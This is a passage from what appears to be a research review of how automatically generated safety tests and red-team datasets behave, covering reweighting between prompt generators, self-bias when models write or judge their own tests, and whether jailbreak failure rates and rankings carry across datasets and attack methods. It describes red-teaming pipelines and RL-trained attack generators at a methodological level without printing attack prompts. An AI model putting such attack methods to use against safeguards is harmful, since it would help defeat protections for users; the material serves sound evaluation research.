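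*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) also provides evidence that models can keep their ranking even when their scores change greatly. Across 1,060 image classifiers trained on one standard dataset, accuracy on the original test almost perfectly predicted accuracy on a recreated one (R² = 0.997, after rescaling both). The same pattern held for satellite images and several other shifts, although accuracy on the new data was often much lower. Miller and colleagues contrast this regularity with the TV bound, which allows almost any pattern.

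They also found exceptions, which are as relevant to safety tests as the rule. Classifiers that detected tumours with 95% accuracy in tissue from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. On wildlife photos, models that had first trained on a larger image collection followed a different trend from models that had not. Chat models from different companies have had different safety training, so they may behave more like these wildlife classifiers than like classifiers that shared all their training data. For example, if one company trained its model heavily on fictional framings and another on long justifications, each model would look safer with a different generator.

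### Reweighting one generator's inputs

If the tester knows how the mix differs, the results on A's inputs can be enough to work out the failure rate on B's. This technique, importance weighting, counts each of A's inputs B(x)/A(x) times:

R(M, B) = Σ A(x) × [B(x)/A(x)] × r(x).

In the invented example, suppose Target 1 receives 1,000 of A's inputs and fails on 40 of the 800 direct requests and 60 of the 200 fictional framings. B writes direct requests 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 times as often as A does, and fictional framings 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times as often. Weighting the failures by these ratios gives 40 × 0.375 + 60 × 3.5 = 225 out of 1,000, or 22.5%, which is Target 1's failure rate on B's inputs.

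Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because most of it now depends on 200 of the inputs. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It is about 390 here, so the estimate from the 1,000 weighted inputs is roughly as precise as one from 390 inputs generated by B itself.

Weighting fails if B writes a kind of input that A never writes. Suppose B's inputs are 30% direct requests, 60% fictional framings and 10% requests from users who claim to be professionals. A's results show how Target 1 behaves on the first two kinds, which contribute 19.5 percentage points to B's failure rate. The other 10% could add anything from 0 to 10 points, so B's failure rate is between 19.5% and 29.5%. Weighting can't narrow that range because A's results include no professional claims.

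*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) shows that even an irrelevant difference can ruin the calculation, using an example much like the two greetings. In the greetings example, no input that starts with "Hi" could have come from the generator that always writes "Hello", so every weight is zero, which makes the estimated failure rate zero too.

Their remedy is to weight by kinds of input instead of by exact text. The tester writes simple rules that sort inputs into kinds, and the weights depend only on how common each kind is in the two sets. On language and image tasks, this made estimates up to three times as accurate as standard weighting. But the estimate is still biased if the rules miss a difference that affects the failure rate. If B wrote more elaborate fiction than A, and Target 1 failed on 45% of B's fiction rather than 30%, the true rate on B's inputs would be 33%, but the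 weighted estimate would still be 22.5%.

Weighting by exact text is rarely practical for generators that are easy to tell apart. The tester seldom knows how likely each generator is to produce a given text and has to estimate the ratio of the two probabilities, often with a classifier that predicts which generator wrote the text. A text with a predicted 99% chance of being B's gets a weight of 99, and one with a 1% chance gets a weight of about 0.01. When the classifier recognises nearly all of A's texts, nearly all of them get weights close to zero, and the estimated failure rate depends on the few that look like B's.

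In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried to estimate the quality of other systems' responses to 4,961 user prompts by weighting one language model's responses. The effective sample size was below 1% of the actual one. Evening out the weights raised it above 80%, but the estimates still ranked only 47% of pairs of systems correctly, about as well as guessing. The first model rarely wrote the kind of response that was typical of the others, and changing the weights could not supply those missing responses. The overlap between models' outputs shrinks quickly as texts get longer, so the problem should be less severe for test prompts, which are usually shorter than these responses.

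The method works better for two versions of one model whose exact probabilities are available. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, used it to estimate how often a safety-trained model still fails. They sampled from an altered version that failed often, then estimated the original's failure rate by reweighting and by extrapolation. Of their 41 final estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. However, reweighting alone once gave a rate 283 times too low because the sample missed a single text with a very large weight.

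Landesberg and Narayan did far better when they collected new responses from every system and corrected an inexpensive judge against a small set of better labels. This method ordered 94% of pairs correctly. The equivalent in a safety test is to send some of B's inputs to the target and grade the responses. Doing so also covers the kinds of input that A never writes.

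## Do models score better on tests they wrote themselves?

The model that generates a safety test is sometimes also one of its targets, as GLM-5.2 was in *Thomson*. Self-bias is the advantage a model has on a test it wrote. It matters most for rankings, because it helps one target but not the others.

Most of the evidence comes from capability tests, which measure how well models do a task. Two studies found clear self-bias on such tests. Much of that bias came from the answer keys and judges, so it may not be the same size on safety tests.

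### Self-bias in mathematics and language understanding

*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) had seven models each write a mathematics test and a language-understanding test, then take one another's tests. The models, since replaced by newer ones, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B. For comparison, all seven also took MATH and MMLU-Pro, two tests written by people.

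Raw scores can't show self-bias, because one model's test may simply be harder than another's. Yuan and colleagues therefore divided each model's score by the average score of a set of reference models on the same test. Let s(M, T) be model M's accuracy on test T, and let avg(T) be the reference models' average accuracy on T. The self-bias of M is

B(M) = s(M, own test) / avg(own test) − s(M, human test) / avg(human test).

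Suppose a model gets 66% on its own test, where the average is 60%, and 70% on the human-written test, where the average is also 70%. Its relative scores are 1.10 and 1.00, so its self-bias is 0.10. In the experiment, self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

The human-written tests are an imperfect baseline for any single model. Some models did relatively worse on almost every machine-written test than on the human-written one. A statistical check suggested that these models, two of the seven in mathematics and four in language understanding, had been trained on the human-written questions. That exposure would make their self-bias look too small and the other models' too large.

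This problem does not affect the averages. The seven models were also the reference models in this experiment, so their relative scores on any one test must average exactly 1. The human-written test therefore cancels out of the average, and 0.103 is how far above 1 the models scored, on average, on their own mathematics tests.

### Wrong labels, question domain and style

Yuan and colleagues considered three sources of self-bias. A model may put wrong answers in the answer key and then repeat the same mistakes when it takes the test. It may choose questions from domains it is good at. It may also find its own writing style easier to understand.

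The test for the effect of wrong labels used human-written questions with answers from the model. The test for the effect of style used the model's paraphrases of the human-written questions with the original answers. The test for the effect of question domain used questions written by the model, which someone else reworded and answered.

| Source of self-bias | Mathematics | Language understanding |
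|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Question domain | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Style | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |

The percentages are shares of the sum of the three parts. That sum is about 0.14 in mathematics and 0.07 in language understanding, which is more than the total self-bias of 0.103 and 0.058, respectively, so the parts must overlap to some extent.

Yuan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to reword and answer the questions because they judged it impractical to hire people for so many combinations. o3-mini's own style and mistakes could have affected the figures for question domain, and it comes from the same company as two of the seven models.

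Wrong labels help the model that wrote them because a model tends to agree with its own answers more than with another model's. Suppose one model answers A to a question 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, while a second model does the opposite. If the first model writes the answer key and later takes the test, its two answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. If the second model writes the key, the first matches it with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. These probabilities are the same whichever answer is right. Yuan and colleagues prove that, averaged over a group of models, marking each model against its own answers never gives a lower expected score than marking it against answers from the whole group.

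### Correcting the bias with several generators

SILENCER is also the name of the team's method for reducing self-bias. It has four steps:

1. Each generator lists the attributes a question can have, such as its topic, with possible values for each. Every generator then sees all the lists, merges the best parts and writes its questions from the merged list.
2. A randomly chosen generator paraphrases each question without changing its meaning.
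3. All the generators answer each question. The one that wrote it compares their answers and reasons with its own and settles on a label.
4. The method combines the tests into one, taking more questions from some generators than from others.

The method calculates the weights in the last step from the models' scores alone, without a human-written test. It starts with equal weights and calculates each model's score on the combined test. It then sets each generator's weight according to how well the scores on that generator's test correlate with the combined scores, and repeats both steps until the weights stop changing.

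The method reduced average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 across three tasks (the third was commonsense reasoning) and two ways of generating questions. The correlation between models' scores on the generated tests and on human-written ones rose from 0.655 to 0.833. These are the results for mathematics with the better of the two ways of generating questions.

| Version of the test | Self-bias | Correlation with human-written test |
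|---|---|---|
| One generator, no correction | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| Steps 1 to 3, equal mix of generators | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| All four steps | 0.014 | 0.939 |

Mixing the generators accounted for most of the reduction in self-bias. Part of the reason is that a model that wrote a third of the questions has its advantage on only a third of the test. The self-bias of an equal mix was 0.031 with three generators and 0.008 with seven. Labels were the largest source of bias, but correcting them alone lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.111, perhaps because most of the wrong labels remained. With the full method, label accuracy (as graded by o3-mini) rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%.

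The weighting could be a poor choice for a safety test because it favours generators whose results agree with the majority's. If only one generator's inputs exposed a dangerous failure in a target, its results would agree less with the others', and the method would take fewer of its questions.

### Writing the test and judging the answers

Many tasks have no single right answer, so a judge has to grade the responses. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and ETH Zurich, measured how much a model gains from writing a test and how much from judging the responses. The main task was translating Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo into English. Models have relatively little training text in these four languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each translated every passage.

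In one version, each model wrote 200 passages per language, and an independent automatic metric called MetricX-QE scored the translations. In another, people had written the passages and each model judged the translations. In the last version, the same model wrote the passages and judged the translations.

Xu and colleagues turned the scores into ranks, with 1 as the best. A model's self-bias is its average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests. A self-bias of −0.5 means that the model ranked half a place higher, on average, on its own test than on the other two. Unlike in the previous study, a negative figure means that the model did better on its own test.

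| The model's role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the passages | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judged the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Did both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

All nine figures are negative, and every model gained more from judging than from writing. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because models that did both had significantly more self-bias than models that only wrote the passages. This conclusion seems well supported only for Claude, since Gemini and GPT-4.1 had less self-bias when they did both than when they only judged. The comparison is inexact because the judge-only version used different passages, but it doesn't suggest that writing the test added to those two models' advantage as judges.

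The bias was large enough to change the rankings. These are the average ranks when the same model wrote and judged the test. They are mostly well below 2 because tied translations share the better rank.

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test, so a customer who let any one of them run the comparison would have chosen that model. GPT's test and Claude's test ranked the three translators in opposite orders (Kendall's tau = −1).

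All three tests did rank the weaker models, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Large and Qwen3 32B, in the same order on translation from Bemba. None of those models had written or judged a test, and the gaps between them were larger. Self-bias is therefore most likely to mislead when a generator is compared with models that perform about as well.

### Repetitive writing and self-bias

To find out why writing the passages helped, Xu and colleagues measured how much each model repeated itself. Their measure, chrF@K, builds on chrF, which scores how many short strings of characters two texts share. For each passage by model A, they averaged its chrF scores against the K most similar passages by model B, with K set to 5. They then averaged the results over all of A's passages. To compare a model with itself, they matched each passage against the model's other passages.

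GPT-4.1's Bemba passages scored 37.8 for similarity to one another, 32.3 to Gemini's and 31.6 to Claude's. Gemini's and Claude's passages were also most similar to others by the same model, even though the instructions asked for different topics, lengths and styles. Some passages malfunctioned and kept repeating the same few words. This happened in 22.3% of Gemini's Bemba and Aymara passages and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's, but in none of Claude's. Gemini was slightly better than the other two models at removing the repetition when it translated its own faulty passages.

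The team then selected 50 of each model's 200 passages per language in three ways and measured the self-bias from writing alone.

| Passages selected | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar to the model's others | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Least similar to the model's others | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |

More diverse passages reduced the bias for all three models. The paper describes the effect as strongest for Gemini and GPT, but its figures show the largest change for Claude (0.25, against 0.07 for Gemini and 0.10 for GPT). When the models also judged, Gemini's self-bias shrank more than before, from −0.400 to −0.250. But Claude's only went from −0.685 to −0.600 and GPT's hardly changed, so selecting better inputs can't be expected to fix a biased judge.

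Asking a model for an answer along with the question may create another bias. When the models had to supply a reference translation with each passage they wrote, translations of those passages scored better than translations of passages written without one. Xu and colleagues infer that the models avoided text they could not translate well. But removing the reference translations did not remove the self-bias.

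### Low-resource languages and English

Self-bias was much weaker when the models wrote the passages in English. It ranged from −0.15 to 0.14 for translation from English into Bemba or Aymara, and from −0.16 to −0.62 for translation from those languages into English. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to models writing varied English but falling back on a few patterns of their own in languages they know less well.

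Their evidence for this is that the three models used a similar proportion of distinct words in English but not in the other languages. The models' English texts may still have had fingerprints, since Sun and colleagues' classifier could easily tell chat models' English texts apart. Strong fingerprints alongside weak self-bias are further evidence that a difference a classifier can detect may have little effect on scores.

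Xu and colleagues also ran a test with open-ended prompts like those people send to chatbots, and reported that self-bias was close to zero in English and Korean. In English, self-bias was close to zero for Gemini (−0.018) and Claude (0.005), but it was −0.205 for GPT-4.1, nearly the same as that model's −0.218 in Bemba.

About half of GPT's figure in English seems to come from its test ranking every model higher. GPT's test also ranked Gemini 0.122 places and Claude 0.107 places better than the other tests did, which can happen if a judge awards many ties. Subtracting the average of those two leaves GPT with an advantage of about 0.09 places. The same adjustment raises the other two models' figures, because their tests ranked their rivals worse than the other tests did.

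| Adjusted advantage on its own test, in places | English | Bemba |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

Self-bias was smaller in English, but all three models had some. A safety test written in a low-resource language would be at greater risk of self-bias than one written in English.

Not every capability test shows self-bias. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) had models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and LLaMA families write text anomaly detection problems, in which the solver looks for something that does not fit. On average, models had about zero advantage on problems from their own family, and no family came first on its own problems. The second result is weak evidence by itself, because if the four families were equally good, it would happen by chance about a third of the time. The paper credits a component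 called the Orchestrator with removing each generator's stylistic habits.

### Safety tests without an answer key

In a simple refusal test, every prompt asks for something harmful and the right response is to refuse. The generator supplies no answers, so its own wrong answers can't raise its score. This removes the source of bias that accounted for 67% and 80% of the sum in Yuan and colleagues' study.

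The other two sources, question domain and style, were small in that study but could be larger in safety tests. Deniz and colleagues point out that rewording a mathematics problem doesn't change its answer, while the response to a harmful request depends on how the target interprets the user's intent and context. The way a generator usually frames requests could therefore affect refusals more than it affects answers to mathematics problems.

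Some safety tests also depend on a judgment about which prompts are harmful. Suppose a model writes one set of harmful requests and one set of harmless ones. A question about medication doses might belong in either. If the model labels it harmful, it will probably also refuse to answer it when tested, and the test will count the refusal as correct. Another model that considers the question harmless and answers it will lose a point.

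Deniz and colleagues designed their benchmark to avoid this. They based the harmful prompts on a database of documented AI incidents and the harmless ones on Wikipedia, so that the labels would not depend on the models being compared. They also used one group of models to adjust the difficulty of the prompts during generation and a separate group to produce the final rankings.

Models judge their own test items differently from other models' items, though not always more favorably. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models refuse to answer when the documents in front of them are contradictory, incomplete or otherwise flawed. Four models wrote the test items and checked their own and one another's work. On average, models approved 91.0% of their own items and 82.1% of others'. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite pattern, with 75.7% approval in self-checks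 and 97.3% in cross-checks. The benchmark includes only items that all four models approved. These figures concern the quality of the items, so they don't show whether a model behaves more safely on items it wrote.

Filtering can also favour certain targets. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had five models write 3,350 questions in Japanese that violated medical ethics guidelines, then kept the 1,935 that at least two of another five models refused to answer. Two of those five, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were later among the 22 targets. A model that helps choose the questions this way will tend to have refused a larger share of the chosen questions than of the original set. This advantage may have faded by the final test, which turned the questions into longer conversations.

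### Is a model safer on its own prompts?

A model could plausibly score better or worse on tests it wrote itself. It may score better because it writes only requests that it recognises as harmful, and so refuses them when it is the target. Similarly, the translation models seemed to avoid text they could not translate. The Mistral filter in *BELLS-O* may be an example, since it seemed to do better on prompts in the Mistral style.

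On the other hand, a model that writes prompts to get past a target's safety training may be especially good at getting past its own. Its own text may also be unusually predictable to it. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) measured how well Llama 3.1 8B could predict different texts, using perplexity, which is 1 for a perfectly predictable text and rises as the text becomes more surprising. The median was 1.32 for its own responses, 2.60 for other small models' responses and 7.04 for responses written by people. But these were ordinary answers, and nobody has shown that models respond less safely to requests that are more predictable to them.

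Measuring self-bias in failure rates requires at least two models, each used as both generator and target. In this invented example, B writes harsher prompts than A.

| | A's prompts | B's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Target A | 10% | 20% |
| Target B | 15% | 21% |

Target B fails more often on its own prompts than on A's, which might suggest that it has no advantage on them. But target A finds B's prompts harder too. Switching from A's prompts to B's adds 10 points to A's failure rate and only 6 to B's. In the notation used earlier, where R(M, G) is target M's failure rate on generator G's inputs, the self-bias is

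[R(A, B) − R(A, A)] − [R(B, B) − R(B, A)] = 10 − 6 = 4 points.

This is the same as adding the two failure rates on the other model's prompts (20% + 15%) and subtracting the two on the models' own prompts (10% + 21%). Differences in the generators' harshness and in the targets' safety cancel out. With only two models, the formula can't show which has the advantage.

Perel (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Modern Large Language Models*, ran a small experiment on this question with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Prompts succeeded 35.625% of the time whether the target or the other model had written them, so the measured self-bias was zero. However, each rate comes from 160 attempts, so the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points. The experiment rules out a very large effect, but not one that could change which of two similar models scores better.

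*JMedEthicBench* could give a more precise answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the user's side of the conversations in advance, so every target received the same messages. The targets included Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Claude and Qwen models. To measure self-bias by family, one could compare each target's scores on its own family's conversations with its scores on the others, using the remaining targets as a baseline. The baseline is needed because some generators may write harder conversations than others.

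### Bias in the judge

Most safety tests need a judge, and judging was the larger source of self-bias in the translation study. A judge may prefer its own answer because it really is better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, allowed for this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, even a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the answering models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

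That study measured the quality of answers. Studies of safety judges have found less self-bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, recalculated its failure rates using one judge model at a time and found no strong tendency for judges to report lower rates for models from their own family. It may be easier to judge impartially whether a response is harmful than which of several answers is best, but neither study tested this.

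*MHSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark of mental-health conversations, also reports no self-preference, but its evidence is weaker. GPT-4o mini judged the responses, and then Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the same ones. The two judges agreed on 60.3% of GPT-3.5's responses and 61.9% of Gemini 2.5's. These similar rates don't rule out bias, because even if each judge were more lenient towards its own family, the two could disagree equally often about both. For five of the eight models tested, the judges' agreement was no better than chance, so at least one judge was probably unreliable.

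Testers often use one company's models in several roles without measuring the effect. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.1 as the evaluator in automated tests of 16 leading models from various developers. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the auditor and every judge, and DeepSeek V4 Pro as one of the three targets. The paper acknowledges that sharing a model family with the auditor and judges may have affected DeepSeek V4 Pro's results but not those of the other two targets.

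## Do results on one red-team dataset predict results on another?

A red-team dataset is a fixed set of prompts meant to make a model behave unsafely. Every target model receives the same prompts, so failure rates are easy to compare within one dataset. A target's failure rate can differ enormously between datasets. The targets' ranking by failure rate is more stable, at least when they differ widely in safety and none has trained on any of the datasets.

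### Tests filtered against one model

Builders of red-team datasets often try their prompts on a model and keep the ones that work, which could make the dataset harder for that model than for others. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found this effect in tests of language understanding. They used 18 models, all long out of date, as filters. For each filter, an algorithm removed the questions that were easy for that model, and all 18 models then answered the remaining questions.

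On one of the four test sets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model filtered it. The ranking also changed depending on which model did the filtering. Some of that was noise, because strong filter models narrowed the scores on two of the test sets to a range of about ten points, where a few questions could change a model's place. But no model rose in the ranking on questions it had filtered itself, and all except the weakest, which had no room to fall, dropped several places.

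This is the opposite of the self-bias in capability tests, where models did better on questions they had written. Filtering questions against a model keeps the ones it gets wrong, so the remaining test is partly made up of that model's mistakes.

### Removing a model family from the pipeline

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, looked for a similar penalty in a safety test. Their pipeline has three steps:

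1. It takes 200 harmful goals from HarmBench, a widely used red-teaming benchmark, as seeds.
2. It runs four existing attack methods on every seed against four small development models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B) and pools the resulting prompts.
3. It tries the prompts on all four development models and keeps the 500 that work on the most of them.

The team first tested 13 models that it had not used to build the set. These included larger and newer relatives of the development models, models from other families, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Ten of the 13 failed more often than the development models did on average, so prompts developed on small open models can work on very different models.

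The main comparison used ten targets. These are their average failure rates on several sets of prompts, all based on the HarmBench goals.

| Set of prompts | Average failure rate |
|---|---|
| HarmBench's own prompts | 18.4% |
| Each attack method by itself | 48.6% to 69.9% |
| 500 prompts chosen at random from the pool | 53.1% |
| The 500 that worked on the most development models | 81.8% |

The last two sets came from the same pool of prompts, written by the same models using the same attack methods. Choosing different prompts from that pool raised the average failure rate by 29 percentage points. Interpreting a failure rate from a dataset like this requires knowing how its builders selected the prompts.

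Zhang and colleagues tested how stable the ranking was by rebuilding the set in five ways and comparing each new ranking with the original. The ten targets form 45 pairs, so each pair that changes order lowers Kendall's tau by about 0.044.

| Change to the pipeline | Kendall's tau | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts instead of 500 | 0.956 | 1 |
| No Gemma model in development | 0.911 | 2 |
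| No OLMo model in development | 0.911 | 2 |
| No Llama models in development | 0.867 | 3 |
| None of the original prompts | 0.822 | 4 |

Dropping a model family changed the ranking no more than building a new set with fresh prompts did. This comparison slightly favors the sets built without one family, which could reuse many of the original prompts, unlike the fresh set. But even four reversals are few. The 95% confidence intervals overlapped for 13 of the 45 pairs in the original ranking, so every reversal could have been between two targets that the test couldn't separate anyway.

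Failure rates hardly changed either. Zhang and colleagues report them for four relatives of the removed models.

| Target | Family removed | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama | 93.8% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3 8B RR, a version hardened against attacks | Llama | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma | 90.2% | 88.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Gemma | 97.4% | 96.8% |

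All four targets did slightly better when their relatives were removed from the development models. The direction of the change matches the results of Phang and colleagues, but the largest change, 1.6 points, is only eight prompts out of 500. Unrelated targets may also have improved, because sets built with fewer development models were less effective in general. The penalty for being related to a development model may be smaller than the penalty in the 2021 study because a prompt had to work on several models to be selected, so the set contained fewer prompts that exploited one model's particular weaknesses. It may also be smaller because the targets were relatives of the development models rather than the same models.

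Zhang and colleagues found no clear family effect in conversations either. Their multi-turn sets fix both sides of the conversation in advance, including replies from one of four development models. Conversations developed on one model worked about as well on the other three.

None of these re-runs measured the generator effect. Zhang and colleagues removed the models that the attacks were developed against and that determined which prompts to keep, but they never changed only the model that wrote the attacks.

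Deniz and colleagues ran a similar check with newer targets, and it has the same limitation. They used three of the targets, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in place of the three small open models that help adjust the difficulty of the prompts. The tau between the two safety rankings was 0.928, about the same as between ordinary re-runs, and refusal rates changed by an average of 0.1 percentage points. The model that wrote the prompts and the separate group of models used to select the final set stayed the same.

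### Predicting the results of stronger attacks

If rankings are stable, a set of prompts that runs quickly might be enough to rank models by how well they would resist a much slower attack. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, tested this on 33 mostly small open models, such as versions of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2. The slow test combined six attack methods, which together produced 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests. A model failed on a request if any of the 727 prompts worked. The simplest quick test sent each request once, unaltered, and took about one second of computing time per request, compared with 29 minutes for the full set of attacks.

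Across model families, the two tests ranked the models similarly (tau = 0.83). Ignoring ties, they disagreed on the order of about one pair of models in twelve. Two other low-compute tests, which need more access to the model than an ordinary user has, did worse, with taus of 0.61 and 0.73.

A model's failure rate on the plain requests was a poor predictor of how high its failure rate would be under attack. Models generally failed on fewer than 5% of the plain requests, except for the models that the attacks could break on almost every request. Two models with plain failure rates of 1% and 3% could therefore have very different failure rates under attack. Some difference between plain and attack failure rates was inevitable because the attacks had 727 attempts and the plain requests had one.

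The good ranking also depended on having enough requests. With fewer than 50, plain requests ranked the models less well than one of the other low-compute tests, because many models had no failures. A model with a true failure rate of 2% has a 36% chance of passing all 50 requests, but only a 0.2% chance of passing all 300. Beyer and colleagues expect safer models to need more requests. Many current models refuse nearly every plain request, so 300 might no longer be enough to rank them.

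The range of models probably helped too. The 33 included some with little safety training and others specially hardened against attacks, and models that differ this much are easy to rank. The five commercial models that Zhou and colleagues tested were closer together, and the tau between original requests and indirect questions was only 0.2.

Beyer and colleagues used the same 300 requests and the same judges for both tests, so only the attack changed. When the requests change as well, rankings can agree much less. Deniz and colleagues compared the rankings from their newly generated safety prompts with those from an existing collection of nine safety tests and found a tau of −0.016, which is essentially no relationship.

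The main reason was that seven of the old collection's tests measured whether models refused harmful requests, while the other two measured whether their output contained harmful language. Refusing readily helped models on the refusal tests but not on the other two. With only the seven refusal tests, the tau rose to 0.670 (95% confidence interval 0.478 to 0.841), which is substantial but still well below the 0.93 between re-runs of the new pipeline.

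Safety scores differed widely between the old collection and the new prompts. Llama 3.3 70B scored 93.8% on the old collection and 51.7% on the new prompts, and Gemini 3 Flash fell from 93.1% to 55.5%. Qwen3.5 27B rose from 85.6% to 99.1%, moving from last place to third among 14 models. These scores include the two tests of harmful language, and the new prompts also differed from the old ones in topic, authorship and selection, so the changes can't be attributed to the generator.

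### Training on one method's prompts

A dataset is also a poor guide to safety if the target has trained on prompts like those in it. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) measured how far such training carries over to other prompts in *Active Attacks*. They set up one small generator model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, in six ways. Two relied on published harmful prompts, and the other four used reinforcement learning that rewarded the generator when the target's response was harmful. One of these four, also called Active Attacks, was the team's own method.

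For each method, the researchers trained a copy of the target to refuse 1,024 of the method's prompts, then tested that copy on prompts from all six methods. They did this with four targets (Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B) and ran everything three times. Prompts from the two simpler methods almost never worked, even on targets without this training, so the table gives the average failure rates on prompts from the other four.

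| Target trained to refuse prompts from | REINFORCE | PPO + Novelty | GFlowNet | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 92% | 82% | 97% | 89% |
| REINFORCE | 0% | 17% | 37% | 55% |
| PPO + Novelty | 13% | 0% | 39% | 49% |
| GFlowNet | 7% | 16% | 2% | 28% |
| Active Attacks | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Before the training, the four methods gave fairly similar results, with failure rates from 82% to 97%. Afterwards, the results depended on which method's prompts the target had been trained on. Targets trained on REINFORCE's prompts had no failures on new REINFORCE prompts but failed on 55% of those from Active Attacks. A developer who tested only with the method used in training would have missed these failures. To find them, the developer would need a held-out generator, meaning one whose inputs were not used to build the test or train the target.

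The ranking also changed when the four trained versions are treated as separate targets. The version trained on REINFORCE's prompts is nearly tied for safest on those prompts but is the least safe on prompts from PPO + Novelty. The tau between the two rankings is −1/3, although a few of the gaps between versions are tiny. The rankings agree much less than those in *Jailbreak Distillation*, where the targets had not trained on the prompts.

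Training on prompts from Active Attacks protected against every attack method, so good results on one dataset can carry over to another if the training prompts are varied enough. Prompts developed against Qwen2.5 1.5B also protected nine larger models. Training on them cut the models' average failure rates across the methods to between 0.7% and 2.5%. With GFlowNet's prompts, those rates ranged from 0.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 38% for Qwen2.5 14B.

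The paper's headline figure, an improvement of more than 400 times over GFlowNet, is less informative. It is the ratio of two failure rates on a single target, 31.28% and 0.07%. The second rate is about two prompts out of roughly 3,000, so one more failure there would have cut the ratio by about a third. The trained Qwen model kept its scores on six general benchmarks, but those do not measure whether it started refusing harmless requests.

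Repeat runs of a single method could also differ widely. On the untrained Gemma model, prompts from PPO + Novelty had an average failure rate of 67% with a standard deviation of 47 points. With three runs, that means nearly all the prompts worked in two runs and almost none in the third. Each generator therefore needs repeat runs. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) similarly tests each method's prompts on targets trained against another method's prompts.

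All of these comparisons used the same underlying generator model, but Yun and colleagues also ran one experiment in which they replaced it. With Active Attacks as the method and Qwen2.5 1.5B as the target, the failure rate was 87.35% when Qwen2.5 1.5B wrote the prompts and 96.84% when Llama 3.2 3B did. This difference of about 9.5 points is the closest these studies come to a clean measurement of the generator's effect for a set of prompts. But the new generator was larger and came from a different family, and testing a single target can't show whether a ranking of targets would change. The paper also reports the same result for the first generator, 87.35% with a standard deviation of 0.15, in an experiment with a different judge, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

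### How much does the generator's capability explain?

A larger generator may be better at writing attacks. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested this with more than 600 generator-target pairs in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. As generators, they used 22 open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Vicuna families, with safety training removed so that the models would not refuse the task. The 29 targets also included closed models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the attacks adapted to the target's replies, so the targets did not all receive the same prompts, but every pair had the same goals and final judge.

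More capable generators succeeded more often. Generators' average success rates had a correlation above 0.84 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The correlation was strongest for the social science questions, and Panfilov and colleagues think this may reflect skill at persuasion.

For each target, they fitted a curve that predicts the failure rate from the gap in capability:

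logit(failure rate) = k × [logit(g) − logit(t)] + b.

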